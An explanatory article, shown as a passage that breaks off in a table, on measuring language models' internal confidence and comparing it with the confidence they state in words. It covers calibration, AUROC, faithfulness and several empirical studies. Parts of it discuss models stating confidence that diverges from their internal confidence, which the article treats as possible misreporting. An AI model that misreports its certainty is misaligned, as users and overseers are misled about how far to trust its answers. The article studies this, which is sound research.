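# Agreement between internal probabilities and stated confidence in language models

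## Probabilities, hidden states and stated confidence in a language model

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained further to follow instructions. There are two kinds of evidence for how certain a model is of an answer. Internal confidence is measured from the computation behind the answer, using the probabilities the model gave to different words, how much its answers vary when the question is repeated, or the numbers inside the network. Stated confidence, also called verbalized confidence, is the certainty the model expresses in its text, for example by writing "I'm 95% sure" or "probably". The two can differ, and either can be wrong about how likely the answer is to be correct.

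### From text to the probability of an answer

A model reads and writes tokens, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, describe as word-pieces of often three or four characters. The network turns each token of the input into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every vector using those of the tokens before it. The vector at a given layer and token position is a hidden state. From the last layer's hidden state at the final position, the network computes one score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

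$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature, normally 1. A lower temperature concentrates probability on the most probable token, and a higher one spreads it more evenly. The program then picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it.

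In an invented example, someone asks a model for the capital of Australia, and the model gives Canberra a probability of 0.70, Sydney 0.25 and Melbourne 0.05. If "Canberra" takes two tokens, "Can" at 0.71 and then "berra" at 0.99, its probability is the product of the two, about 0.70. The model correctly answers "Canberra" and adds that it is "95% sure".

The product of token probabilities shrinks as answers get longer, so researchers often replace it with an average per token. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) uses the geometric mean, which for the two tokens of "Canberra" is the square root of 0.70, or 0.84. Farquhar and colleagues also adjust for length, which they say has had some empirical success but has little theory behind it.

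### Other measures of internal confidence

A second weakness of token probabilities is that the model divides probability among different wordings of the same answer. "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" each get a share, even if all the model's answers name the same city. Two measures avoid this problem by comparing what answers mean.

The simpler method is sampling agreement. In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) sample 20 more answers to the same question and calculate the share that do not contradict the model's original answer. In the Canberra case, about 14 of the 20 would agree, for a score of 0.70, though with so few samples a score of 0.60 or 0.80 would not be unusual. A vague reply such as "a city in the south-east" counts as agreement because it does not contradict the original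 answer.

Semantic entropy, the method of Farquhar and colleagues, measures the spread of the answers. The researcher samples several of them, has a language model check which ones imply each other in both directions, and groups those together as one meaning. Adding up the probabilities within each group gives $P(c)$, the probability of meaning $c$, and the semantic entropy is

$$-\sum_c P(c)\,\ln P(c)$$

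Semantic entropy is zero when every answer means the same thing and grows as the answers spread over more meanings. For three meanings with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, it is 0.75, compared with 1.10 for an even three-way split. If the 0.70 for Canberra were split into 0.40 for "Canberra" and 0.30 for "It's Canberra", entropy over the raw strings would rise to 1.22, but semantic entropy would stay at 0.75. When a system's probabilities aren't available, counting the answers in each group works nearly as well. Semantic entropy describes the model's uncertainty about the question rather than about a particular answer, so it would still be 0.75 if the model had replied "Sydney". It also doesn't detect falsehoods that a model has learned thoroughly. A model that had absorbed the common belief that Sydney is the capital would give the same wrong answer every time, with an entropy near zero.

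P(True) comes from Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They show the model a question with a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is "(A) True" or "(B) False", and read off the probability of the first option. P(True) counts as internal because the researcher uses the probability behind the model's judgement of its own answer, not the word it writes. It takes a second pass through the network with a different prompt, so it need not equal 0.70. Suppose it is 0.80 for Canberra. Kadavath and colleagues found that without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was mostly near 0.5 and poorly calibrated. Examples improved the calibration, and on short-answer tasks, showing the model several of its other answers also helped.

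A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that predicts from a model's hidden state whether its answer is right. To train one, a researcher runs the model on questions with known answers, stores a hidden state for each, and records whether the model was right. The trained probe returns a probability, such as 0.60 for the answer "Canberra". The probes in *No Answer Needed* (2025) make this prediction from the question alone, in one pass, whereas sampling methods typically need 10 to 20 answers. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains the classifier to predict semantic entropy instead of correctness. A probe's output depends partly on its training examples, and the one Farquhar and colleagues trained performed worse when the new questions came from a different dataset. These measures may rank a model's answers differently, and the choice among them can change a study's result.

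### Percentages, categories and hedges

Language models commonly state confidence as a percentage, a category from a fixed set, or a hedge inside the answer, such as "I think it's Canberra". Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, trained a model to write either a number such as "61%" or one of five labels. *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty* (2024) uses 16 hedging phrases, from "certain" through "chances are about even" to "impossible".

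Comparing verbal expressions of confidence with probabilities requires turning the words into numbers. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) did this in two ways in *Just Ask for Calibration*. The first used a survey in which 123 people said what probability each phrase conveyed to them. The second used the model's accuracy on a separate set of questions when it chose that phrase. Yona and colleagues define the decisiveness of a claim as the probability a reader would give it based only on the response. An unhedged answer of "Canberra" would score close to 1.

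A statement of confidence, in any form, is also generated text. The model produces "95" the same way it produced "Canberra", from a new set of token probabilities, and no step copies the earlier probability of 0.70 into the statement. If the stated confidence matches that probability, training must have caused the match.

| Measure | What it uses | Canberra example |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | product over the answer's tokens | 0.70 |
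| Length-adjusted probability | geometric mean per token | 0.84 |
| Sampling agreement | 20 further answers | about 0.70 |
| Semantic entropy | spread over meanings; higher is less certain | 0.75 |
| P(True) | probability of "True" in a second prompt | 0.80 (assumed) |
| Probe | classifier on a hidden state | 0.60 (assumed) |
| Stated confidence | the text the model writes | 0.95 |

### Calibration, AUROC and faithfulness

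A model's confidence is calibrated when it matches the model's accuracy, meaning that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Calibration is a property of many answers together, so one correct answer, such as naming Canberra as Australia's capital with 95% confidence, cannot show whether a model is calibrated.

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers. For example, if a model gives 95% confidence on 60 of 100 questions and gets 42 of them right, its accuracy in that bin is 0.70 and the gap is 0.25. If it gives 60% confidence on the other 40 and gets 24 right, the gap is 0. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.15. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with the same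 number of answers in each. Other papers divide the bins differently, so small differences in ECE between papers mean little.

A model can have a low ECE even when its stated confidence is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Tian and colleagues point out that a system that guesses at random on yes-or-no questions and always reports 50% has a perfect ECE. AUROC detects this problem. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The model in the 100-question example has an AUROC of only 0.55 because most of its right answers and most of its wrong ones got the same "95%". AUROC depends only on how the answers are ranked by confidence, so halving every stated confidence would change the ECE but not the AUROC.

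Faithfulness compares stated confidence with internal confidence, whereas both earlier scores compare confidence with the truth. Yona and colleagues define it as one minus the average gap between the decisiveness of each claim in a response and the model's sampling agreement on that claim. The Canberra claim has a decisiveness of 0.95 and a sampling agreement of 0.70, so its faithfulness is 1 − |0.95 − 0.70| = 0.75. "I'm about 70% sure" would have scored 1 because its decisiveness would have matched the sampling agreement.

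Suppose two models each have a sampling agreement of 0.70 on every one of 100 questions like the Canberra one. If the first states 70% confidence every time and gets 40 right, it is perfectly faithful but badly calibrated, because it accurately reports an internal confidence that is too high. If the second states 95% confidence every time and gets 95 right, it is perfectly calibrated, but its faithfulness is only 0.75 because its sampled answers disagree far more often than its stated confidence implies. This can happen when a model's most probable answer is nearly always correct even though the model assigns some probability to others. In *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey of research on models' assessment of their own performance, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) call the match between stated and internal uncertainty "faithful calibration" and also warn that it can differ from ordinary calibration.

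### Early experiments, 2020 to 2023

The first studies were about probabilities. In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) found that the answer probabilities of T5, BART and GPT-2 did not match the models' accuracy.

In May 2022, Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in words. They had it answer about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems, then trained it to give, with each answer, its own average accuracy on problems of that type. They tested it on other kinds of arithmetic. On questions with several correct answers ("Name any prime number below 208?"), the squared error was 22.0 for the stated confidence and 37.4 for the answer's token probability, which is a poor measure of confidence when the total probability is split among many correct answers. On multiplication and division, the token probability did better, with an error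 of 10.4 against 15.5 for the stated confidence.

Lin and colleagues noted that such results don't show honesty, since a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person without sharing that person's beliefs. They argued that GPT-3 was doing more than imitating. A probe on GPT-3's representations of the question and answer could partly separate right answers from wrong ones, and 50 examples in the prompt worked almost as well as the full training, which suggests that the model already represented something related to its own accuracy. They called this evidence tentative. It is also weakened by the training target, which was accuracy on a type of problem. An easy sum in a hard category therefore got a low label, and a model could do well by learning which categories are hard.

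Two months later, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic published the P(True) experiments, on models of up to 52 billion parameters. Nearly all were base models, which are trained only to predict text. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models' probabilities were well calibrated, and calibration generally improved with size. The researchers also briefly examined a model trained further by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the responses people prefer. That model looked badly overconfident, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected this on three tests. The same adjustment would turn 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 into roughly 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17, with Canberra still first. Kadavath and colleagues also tried having models state a percentage in plain language, but early trials brought no major gains, and they went on with a trained classifier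 instead. The paper's well-known positive results are therefore about probabilities, not stated confidence.

By 2023 most people were using instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow instructions and chat. Tian and colleagues tested five of them on trivia, school science and questions that invite common misconceptions, and found that stated scores were usually better calibrated than probabilities. On trivia, using stated scores instead of probabilities lowered ECE from 0.140 to 0.068 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.078 to 0.024 for GPT-4. Asking for four guesses with a probability for each helped further, reducing GPT-3.5's ECE on the science questions from 0.234 with one guess to 0.065. But Claude 1's ECE on the science questions was higher when it stated its confidence (0.265 against 0.216). On trivia its ECE improved, but a separate score for ranking right answers above wrong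 ones dropped from 0.915 to 0.839.

Probabilities were not available for several of the models in that comparison, so Tian and colleagues estimated them from ten sampled answers per question, which makes their baseline a form of sampling agreement. If stated confidence had simply repeated this agreement, it would have had the same calibration error. Where stated confidence was much better calibrated, it must have differed from the sampling agreement. The result therefore supports the calibration of stated confidence but, if anything, counts against its faithfulness as Yona and colleagues later defined it.

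The advantage has not held everywhere. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites measurements showing that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters output near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not their answers are correct. According to the review of methods in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), prompting alone does not consistently correct overconfidence.

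### What a user can see

Many deployed systems do not give users their token probabilities. Anthropic's documentation page *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, for programmers who use Claude through software written for OpenAI's models, lists the request for log probabilities (the logarithms of token probabilities) as "Ignored". On OpenAI's developer forum, the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". Developers in the thread did get some log probabilities from GPT-5.1 and several later models, and the requests they posted had reasoning switched off. According to a reply in another thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, the restriction began with o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. A thread on Google's forum, *Get logprobs at output token level*, contains a similar complaint about the older Gemini 2.0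 Flash.

A programmer can still estimate sampling agreement by sending the same question many times and paying for each reply. Reading hidden states requires the model's weights, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not release for their leading models. A chat user could ask for Australia's capital twenty times and tally the answers. Otherwise they see only "Canberra" and "95% sure", and cannot tell from those words whether the model's internal probability is 0.95 or 0.99.

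## Which internal quantity counts as the model's confidence

Token probability, sampling agreement, semantic entropy, P(True) and a probe's output are all called internal confidence, but they measure certainty about different things. Token probability applies to one wording, given the text before it, sampling agreement to a claim, and semantic entropy to the question. P(True) applies to an answer already written, which need not be the model's own. A probe that takes only the question as input predicts whether the model will answer correctly. If the model in the Canberra example replied "Sydney", token probability and sampling agreement would both drop to about 0.25 and P(True) would need recomputing, but semantic entropy and the probe's output would stay the same.

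### Many wordings, shared errors and a die

Suppose a model always explains correctly why the sky is blue, but divides its probability evenly among 1,000 wordings of the explanation. Each wording then has a probability of only 0.001. Taking the geometric mean per token would still give a ten-token wording a score of only 0.50.

For measures that compare meanings, the hard case is a mistake that the model keeps repeating. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, took each model's most probable answer to trivia and science questions and drew 15 more samples. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original wrong answer. They then tested how well each measure separated right answers from the self-consistent errors, and from the other errors. These are the AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B on the science questions:

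| Measure | Other errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe trained on trivia | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Probe trained on science questions | 0.92 | 0.79 |

The large drop for semantic entropy was almost guaranteed, because the researchers selected these errors for having no spread. The drops in the other rows are more informative, because they suggest that a thoroughly learned mistake looks more like knowledge by every measure, including those that use hidden states. Adding a probe on a second model's hidden states raised the last figure from 0.79 to 0.87. This fits their finding that different models rarely make the same self-consistent errors. Self-consistent errors did not become much rarer as models grew, though other errors did.

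Some of the unanimity comes from the sampling temperature of 0.5. At that setting, the Canberra probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 become about 0.88, 0.11 and 0.005, and the chance that 15 samples all say "Canberra" rises from 0.5% to about 15%. But other studies also find unanimous errors. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) reports some in a very small sample of errors on 99 trivia questions. DeepSeek Flash made nine errors, and for four of them, three further samples all repeated the mistake. The same happened for two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight errors.

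Other signals can remain informative when agreement across samples is not. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that, among answers to which models gave a probability of at least 0.95, agreement had an AUROC of 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen-8B. Entropy over the whole vocabulary, which also depends on how the remaining probability is spread, had AUROCs of 0.686 and 0.732, respectively. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) proposes applying semantic entropy to the model's reasons instead of its answers, on the hypothesis that samples with the same false belief will each contain a different justification.

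Random choices pose a different problem, because a model asked to roll a fair die should give each face a probability of 1/6 while being certain that 1/6 is correct. *Certain but not Probable?* (Toney-Wails and Wails, 2025) tested this and nine other random choices on GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat, asking only for the result and running each prompt five times. GPT-4.1 rolled a 4 every time, with an average probability of 0.96, or 0.924 when the prompt said the die was fair. It gave heads a probability above 0.99 when asked to flip a coin. In follow-up chats, however, both models described the correct distributions. The chats were informal, but GPT-4.1 can almost certainly give the correct odds for a die. The 0.96 therefore measures its tendency to write "4", not its belief about how likely a die is to land on 4.

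The DeepSeek figures are harder to interpret. When the prompt didn't include the word "fair", all five of DeepSeek's rolls were 4s, but the average probability reported for them was 0.3. At that average, the chance of rolling five 4s in a row under ordinary sampling is at most 0.24%.

A model that did give each face of the die equal probability would have a semantic entropy of $\ln 6$, or 1.79, more than twice the value in the Canberra example, even though it lacks no information about the die.

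### Best guesses and probabilities

Wagner and Abend (2025), in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, give a reason to expect such mismatches. They distinguish between how often text continues in a certain way, which response a model should give, and how likely an event is. For example, a coin might land heads 60% of the time, while text about coin tosses mentions heads more often than that. A model that imitates the text would then give heads a probability above 0.6. A model asked to guess an unseen toss does best by always answering "heads", which means giving that answer a probability of 1. Only a model asked how likely heads is should answer 0.6.

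The same reasoning applies to facts. If the evidence available to a model makes Canberra 70% likely to be Australia's capital, the most accurate policy is to answer "Canberra" every time and say "I'm 70% sure". Under the definition of Yona and colleagues, that response would have a faithfulness of only 0.70, because the sampling agreement is 1 while the stated confidence is 0.70. Wagner and Abend therefore argue that such gaps don't show that models convey their uncertainty badly. In their view, asking for an explicit probability is the only common method that is meant to estimate the chance that an answer is right.

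The objection is sound about what a probability has to mean, but less conclusive about what existing models' probabilities do mean. A model that had fully adopted the best-guess policy would give its best guess a probability near 1 on every question, so its probabilities would carry no information about correctness. Real models fall somewhere between this extreme and good calibration. In the experiments of Kadavath and colleagues, raising the temperature largely corrected overconfidence, as one would expect if reinforcement learning had pushed a calibrated base model part of the way towards always giving its best guess.

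### One answer scored in three contexts

Even a single measure can give very different values for the same answer, because a token probability depends on the text before the answer, which the researcher has to choose. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) measured the effect of this choice in five open instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They tested each model on four datasets covering trivia, school science, common misconceptions and exam subjects, for a total of 20 settings with 734 to 1,155 questions each. Each model answered every question once, using a prompt from Tian and colleagues that asks for a best guess and the probability that it is correct. Kim and Kang then held the answer, the stated confidence and the correctness label fixed, and computed the answer's length-adjusted token probability after three different texts.

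In the bare context, the model receives the question followed by "Answer:", and its reply starts with the answer. In the second context, "Answer:" is at the start of the reply instead. The third context is the one in which the model had produced the answer, with the full prompt and a reply that starts with "Guess:".

| Score, averaged over 20 settings | Mean | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token score, bare context | 0.149 | 0.568 | 0.309 |
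| Token score, reply starts "Answer:" | 0.185 | 0.549 | 0.297 |
| Token score, original prompt and "Guess:" | 0.732 | 0.757 | 0.308 |
| Stated confidence | | 0.702 | 0.433 |

Stated confidence had a higher AUROC than the token score in the bare context and a lower one in the original context. The token score's AUROC was higher in the original context in all 20 settings. Since AUROC depends only on ranking, the context must have changed the order of the answers as well as the size of the scores. The token score's average ECE hardly changed, but only because its errors in the two contexts were similar in size and opposite in direction. The score was below accuracy in 18 settings in the bare context and above it in all 20 in the original context. The better-calibrated signal changed with the context in 8 of the 20 settings, and the better-ranking signal also changed in 8. These counts include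 only changes where the 95% intervals excluded a tie in both contexts. The better-ranking signal changed in 13 settings by the point estimates alone.

Most of the effect comes from telling the model to answer briefly. With "Answer:" at the start of the reply, changing the prompt from the plain question to one asking for only a short guess raised the token score's AUROC from 0.549 to 0.722 and its mean from 0.185 to 0.562. Also asking for a probability did not improve the ranking. The short-guess instruction probably helps because a chat model given a bare question tends to begin with a full sentence, so "Canberra" is improbable as the first word however well the model knows the answer. The multiple-choice results fit this explanation, since even the bare prompt there asks for a single letter, and the same signal always ranked answers better.

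Scores in the original context are also biased toward the answers generated there. Kim and Kang collected a second answer to each question using the short-guess instruction. The two answers scored almost the same in the bare context, but in the original context the answer generated there scored 0.187 higher on average. The shift between contexts also appeared in four larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters. It was weaker in base models, where the AUROC rose in only 9 of 20 settings.

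Kim and Kang conclude that no context is neutral, and they recommend measuring the token score in the prompt where someone will use it. In the bare context, where the mean score is 0.149, a program that withheld every answer scoring under 0.5 would withhold at least 70% of answers. In the original context, the same threshold could let most of them through. The study covers short English answers from open models without reasoning, so the size of the effect in long answers or in the leading commercial systems is unknown.

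### Keeping statement, score and label on the same answer

A comparison must also follow what Kim and Kang call the alignment rule, which requires the stated confidence, the token score and the correctness label to refer to the same answer. A researcher can easily break this rule by scoring the reference answer instead of the model's answer. For example, a model might answer "Sydney" and state 95% confidence, while the researcher computes the probability of "Canberra". When Kim and Kang made this substitution on purpose in the original context, the mean token score fell from 0.732 to 0.273, but its AUROC rose from 0.757 to 0.783. The rise makes sense because a model that gives the reference answer a high probability has usually answered correctly, but this score can be computed only when the correct answer is already known.

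Semantic entropy is a poor match for stated confidence in a particular answer, because it measures how much the model's sampled answers to a question vary in meaning. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compares stated confidence with the probability of the chosen option in classification tasks, and with semantic entropy in open-ended ones. The mismatch in the open-ended tasks affects how to interpret the correlations such studies report.

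Stated confidence also has measurement problems. Kim and Kang wrote an answer of their choosing after "Guess:" and let the model supply only the probability. On the trivia questions, models gave the dataset's main form of a correct answer 0.114 more confidence than the first alternative form listed, although both were correct. Across all four datasets, they gave the correct answer only 0.056 more than another model's wrong answer to the same question. The two got equal confidence in 46% of pairs, and the wrong answer got more in 22%. The models themselves had answered only 23.6% of these questions correctly, so the margin is small partly because they didn't know the answers. They did lower their confidence for obviously unsuitable answers, to 0.183 on average. On questions a model had got wrong, it gave its own wrong answer 0.044 more than another model's wrong answer and about as much as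 the correct one. The model wasn't told who had written an answer, so it may have been agreeing with its own belief rather than favoring its own text.

Kim and Kang turn these results into a checklist for anyone comparing the two signals. A report should give:

- the prompt and decoding method that produced the answer, and confirmation that the score and the label both use that answer;
- the full text before the scored answer, including the chat formatting, and the place where the answer starts;
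- the way token probabilities are combined, the rule for marking answers correct and the answer format;
- a ranking measure such as AUROC alongside ECE, with the ECE method and its bins;
- paired intervals for the difference, with a winner named only where they exclude zero;
- the source and exact wording of any answer supplied to the model.

In the bare context, requiring answers to match the reference exactly, rather than only contain it, changed the ECE comparison by 0.181, while switching the ECE estimator changed it by at most 0.027.

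### Whether any measure is the model's own confidence

Philosophers call a degree of belief in a proposition a credence. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that researchers usually mean it literally when they attribute confidence to a model. They also argue that it is plausible but unproven that models have credences, and that current methods might not measure them even if they exist. The main problem they see with output probabilities is that models assign these to tokens, whereas credences are about propositions. *Are language models rational?* (2024) raises the same problem.

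Suppose a model is asked whether Canberra is the capital of Australia and gives "Yes" a probability of 0.60, "Sure" 0.10, "No" 0.15, "Probably" 0.12 and irrelevant words 0.03. Taking "Yes" alone gives a credence of 0.60. Adding "Sure", which means the same, gives 0.70. Dividing that by 0.85, the total probability of the clear affirmations and denials, gives 0.82. This last step excludes "Probably" along with the irrelevant words, although "Probably" is a valid answer. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine the probability of the word "Yes" with the degree of belief that "Probably" expresses. Rewording the question would also change all these numbers.

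Sampling has a similar problem, because the user's temperature and sampling method affect how often answers agree. Keeling and Street suggest sampling at a temperature of 1 without cutting off unlikely tokens, since this reproduces the distribution the model learned. They still find no established reason why an answer's frequency should equal a credence, and the best-guess policy is a reason it might not.

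P(True) is at least about the right thing, the correctness of a particular answer. But when Meyer and colleagues reworded the request for it, the score for the same answer changed by 0.043 to 0.084 on average. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that confidence signals also diverge within a conversation. Probes often predict errors best, but they learn from labels that a researcher supplies. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), the best supervised probe on Mistral-7B reached an AUROC of 0.890, while the best of five features computed without labels reached 0.621. The probe's performance shows that the hidden states contain information about correctness, but not that the model uses that information as its confidence.

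None of these quantities has been shown to be the model's own confidence. A good candidate would stay roughly constant when the question is reworded and would help explain the model's behavior, such as whether it answers or abstains. Until researchers find one, the choice depends on the purpose. To catch errors, one can use whichever score ranks answers best in the intended setting, even if it comes from a probe trained on outside labels. Predicting whether a second request would produce the same answer requires sampling agreement at the temperature in use. Testing whether a model's stated confidence is faithful is harder, because the internal measure has to concern the same claim and a mismatch may come from a flaw in the measure. A gap that appears with both sampling agreement and P(True) is better evidence of misreporting than a gap with only one of them.

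## Three kinds of agreement, and how closely models show them

After choosing an internal measure, researchers still have to decide what counts as agreement with stated confidence. Association means the two signals rise and fall together from one answer to the next. Closeness means the two numbers are near each other. Calibration compares each signal separately with how often the model is right. A model can score well on one and badly on the others.

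### Association, closeness and calibration

Let $x_i$ be the internal confidence in answer $i$ and $y_i$ the stated confidence, for $n$ answers with averages $\bar x$ and $\bar y$. The Pearson correlation measures how nearly the pairs fall on a straight line:

$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{x_i-\bar x}{s_x}\cdot\frac{y_i-\bar y}{s_y}$$

Here $s_x$ and $s_y$ are the standard deviations of the two signals, each the square root of the average squared distance from the signal's mean. The correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. The Spearman correlation applies the same formula to the ranks of the values, so only their order matters. When no values tie, it simplifies to

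$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of answer $i$. Models often repeat a few round numbers, and with many ties this shortcut is inaccurate.

A simple measure of closeness is the mean gap:

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |x_i-y_i|$$

Calibration also requires knowing which answers were right. The ECE is then computed once for the internal signal and once for the stated one.

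Two invented models show how association and closeness come apart:

| | Internal confidence | Stated confidence | Correlation | Mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.55, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85, 0.95 | 0.91, 0.93, 0.95, 0.97, 0.99 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Model B | 0.70, 0.75, 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 | 0.80 every time | none | 0.06 |

Model A's stated confidence is always 0.8 plus a fifth of its internal confidence. Anyone who knew this rule could recover the internal value exactly, but a user who took a stated "91%" literally would be far from the internal value of 0.55. Model B's stated confidence is never off by more than 0.10, but it is the same for every answer, so a user can't tell which answers the model is less sure of. Its correlation is also undefined, because the formula divides zero by zero. The faithfulness score of Yona and colleagues is one minus this kind of gap between stated and internal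 confidence, so it would be higher for model B (0.94) than for model A (0.80).

Neither column shows whether a model is calibrated. Suppose model A is right 55% of the time when its internal confidence is 0.55, 65% of the time at 0.65, and so on. Its internal confidence is then perfectly calibrated, and its stated confidence has an ECE of 0.20. If it is instead right 95% of the time at every level, its internal confidence has an ECE of 0.20, and its stated confidence has an ECE of zero with ten equal-width bins. The correlation and the mean gap are the same in both cases.

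### First measurements

In *Confidence Under the Hood*, Kumar, Morabito and colleagues (2024) coined the term "confidence-probability alignment" for the Spearman correlation between a model's token probabilities and its stated certainty. They gave six models multiple-choice questions from five datasets covering common sense, school science and riddles. They measured internal confidence as the probability of the chosen option's letter divided by the total probability of all the option letters. To measure stated certainty, they used a second prompt that showed the model the question, the options and its own answer, attributed to "a language model". The model then chose one of six labels, scored from 1.0 for "very certain" to 0 for "very uncertain".

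GPT-4 had the highest correlation on every dataset, from 0.35 to 0.47. Text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 trained with human feedback, had correlations from 0.25 to 0.40, and its predecessor text-davinci-002 had correlations from 0.13 to 0.19. The oldest GPT-3 version had a correlation of about zero. Two small open models, Phi-2 and Zephyr-7B, had correlations from −0.14 to 0.15 and sometimes failed to pick a label. The rise across the OpenAI models is consistent with human feedback improving the correlation, but those models also differ in other ways.

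The wording of the request mattered less than Kumar and colleagues suggest. On text-davinci-003, their full prompt, with its third-person framing, list of options and verbal scale, averaged 0.31 over the five datasets. A plain numerical scale had the same average, although they call the full prompt the most effective.

Some of the mismatches that Kumar and colleagues list may not be errors of self-report. When asked "Where did you meet your best friend since Kindergarten?", GPT-4 gave "School" a probability of 0.99 and then chose the confidence label corresponding to 0.20. They class this as internal overconfidence. But the 0.99 may only mean that "School" is the best option on the list, and the low label may be a sensible response to a question that has no true answer for a language model.

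Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, asked four models to add "certain" or "uncertain" to short factual answers. Across individual questions, Spearman correlations between these labels and token probability ranged from 0.13 to 0.38. They then sorted the questions by token probability into ten bins, averaged both signals in each bin and correlated the averages. Six of the eight correlations rose to between 0.75 and 0.95, and the other two were 0.12 and 0.48. Averaging cancels much of the variation between individual answers, so it can reveal a trend too weak to predict much about any single answer.

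### Thirty models and ten tasks

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Hefan Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) made a much larger comparison, covering 16 base models and 14 instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Eight of the ten tasks had fixed answer options, with up to 200 questions each. These eight ranged from judging whether a sentence is grammatical to answering exam questions. The models gave a confidence score from 0 to 10 with each answer. The researchers divided this score by ten and compared it with the probability the model assigned to the option it chose.

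The correlation between the two signals across questions, calculated separately for each combination of task, model and prompt, averaged 0.135. If both signals were normally distributed, a correlation of that size would mean that the answer with the higher stated confidence also had the higher internal confidence in about 54% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

When Zhang and colleagues instead averaged each signal within each combination, the correlation between the averages was 0.483. Much of this correlation arises because instruction-tuned models generally had higher averages than base models on both signals. The correlation was only 0.261 among base models and −0.005 among instruction-tuned models. Suppose a base model averages 0.60 internally and 0.70 in its statements, while an instruction-tuned model averages 0.90 on both. The averages rise together even if the two signals are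 unrelated from question to question within each model. The relevant figure for deciding whether to trust a particular answer is 0.135.

Paired comparisons of the two types of model gave different results for the three kinds of agreement:

| Average | Base | Instruction-tuned | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation across questions | 0.118 | 0.172 | 0.054 |
| Distance between the signals | 0.241 | 0.271 | 0.044 |
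| ECE of stated confidence | 0.191 | 0.287 | below 0.001 |

The instruction-tuned models were much worse calibrated than the base models. Their correlation was slightly higher, which could be chance, and their distance was slightly larger. Correlation tended to rise with size among the base models but stayed flat or fell among the instruction-tuned ones.

Zhang and colleagues used semantic entropy for the two open-ended tasks, reversing its sign so that higher values meant more certainty. On trivia, the instruction-tuned version had the higher correlation in nine of the ten Llama and Mistral pairs, with values up to 0.59. On questions about a passage, correlations ranged only from −0.15 to 0.25. The example answers in these prompts had random confidence scores, which may have taught the models that the scores were arbitrary and so lowered the correlations.

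The paper's abstract says that association improves on easier items, but the evidence for this is weak. To compare tasks with different numbers of options $K$, the researchers rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 1:

$$\text{normalized accuracy} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/K}{1 - 1/K}$$

Across the eight tasks, the correlation between the signals rose by 0.36 per unit of normalized accuracy, with a 95% interval from −0.84 to 1.56. The interval excludes zero only in a sensitivity check by Zhang and colleagues that leaves out a task about humorous misspellings of artist and film names, where accuracy was low and the correlation high. Within single combinations of model and prompt, 30 of 45 slopes were positive, but their average was only 0.03 and its interval included zero. The analysis also compares whole tasks, which differ in more than difficulty, so it cannot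 show that the association is stronger on easier questions within a task.

### Prompts and narrow ranges of scores

Zhang and colleagues also put short remarks before the questions, using three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters:

| Text added to the prompt | Mean stated score (0 to 10) | Correlation with option probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.266 |
| Criticism of earlier answers | 8.61 | 0.146 |
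| Praise | 8.81 | 0.130 |
| Irrelevant remarks | 8.65 | 0.178 |
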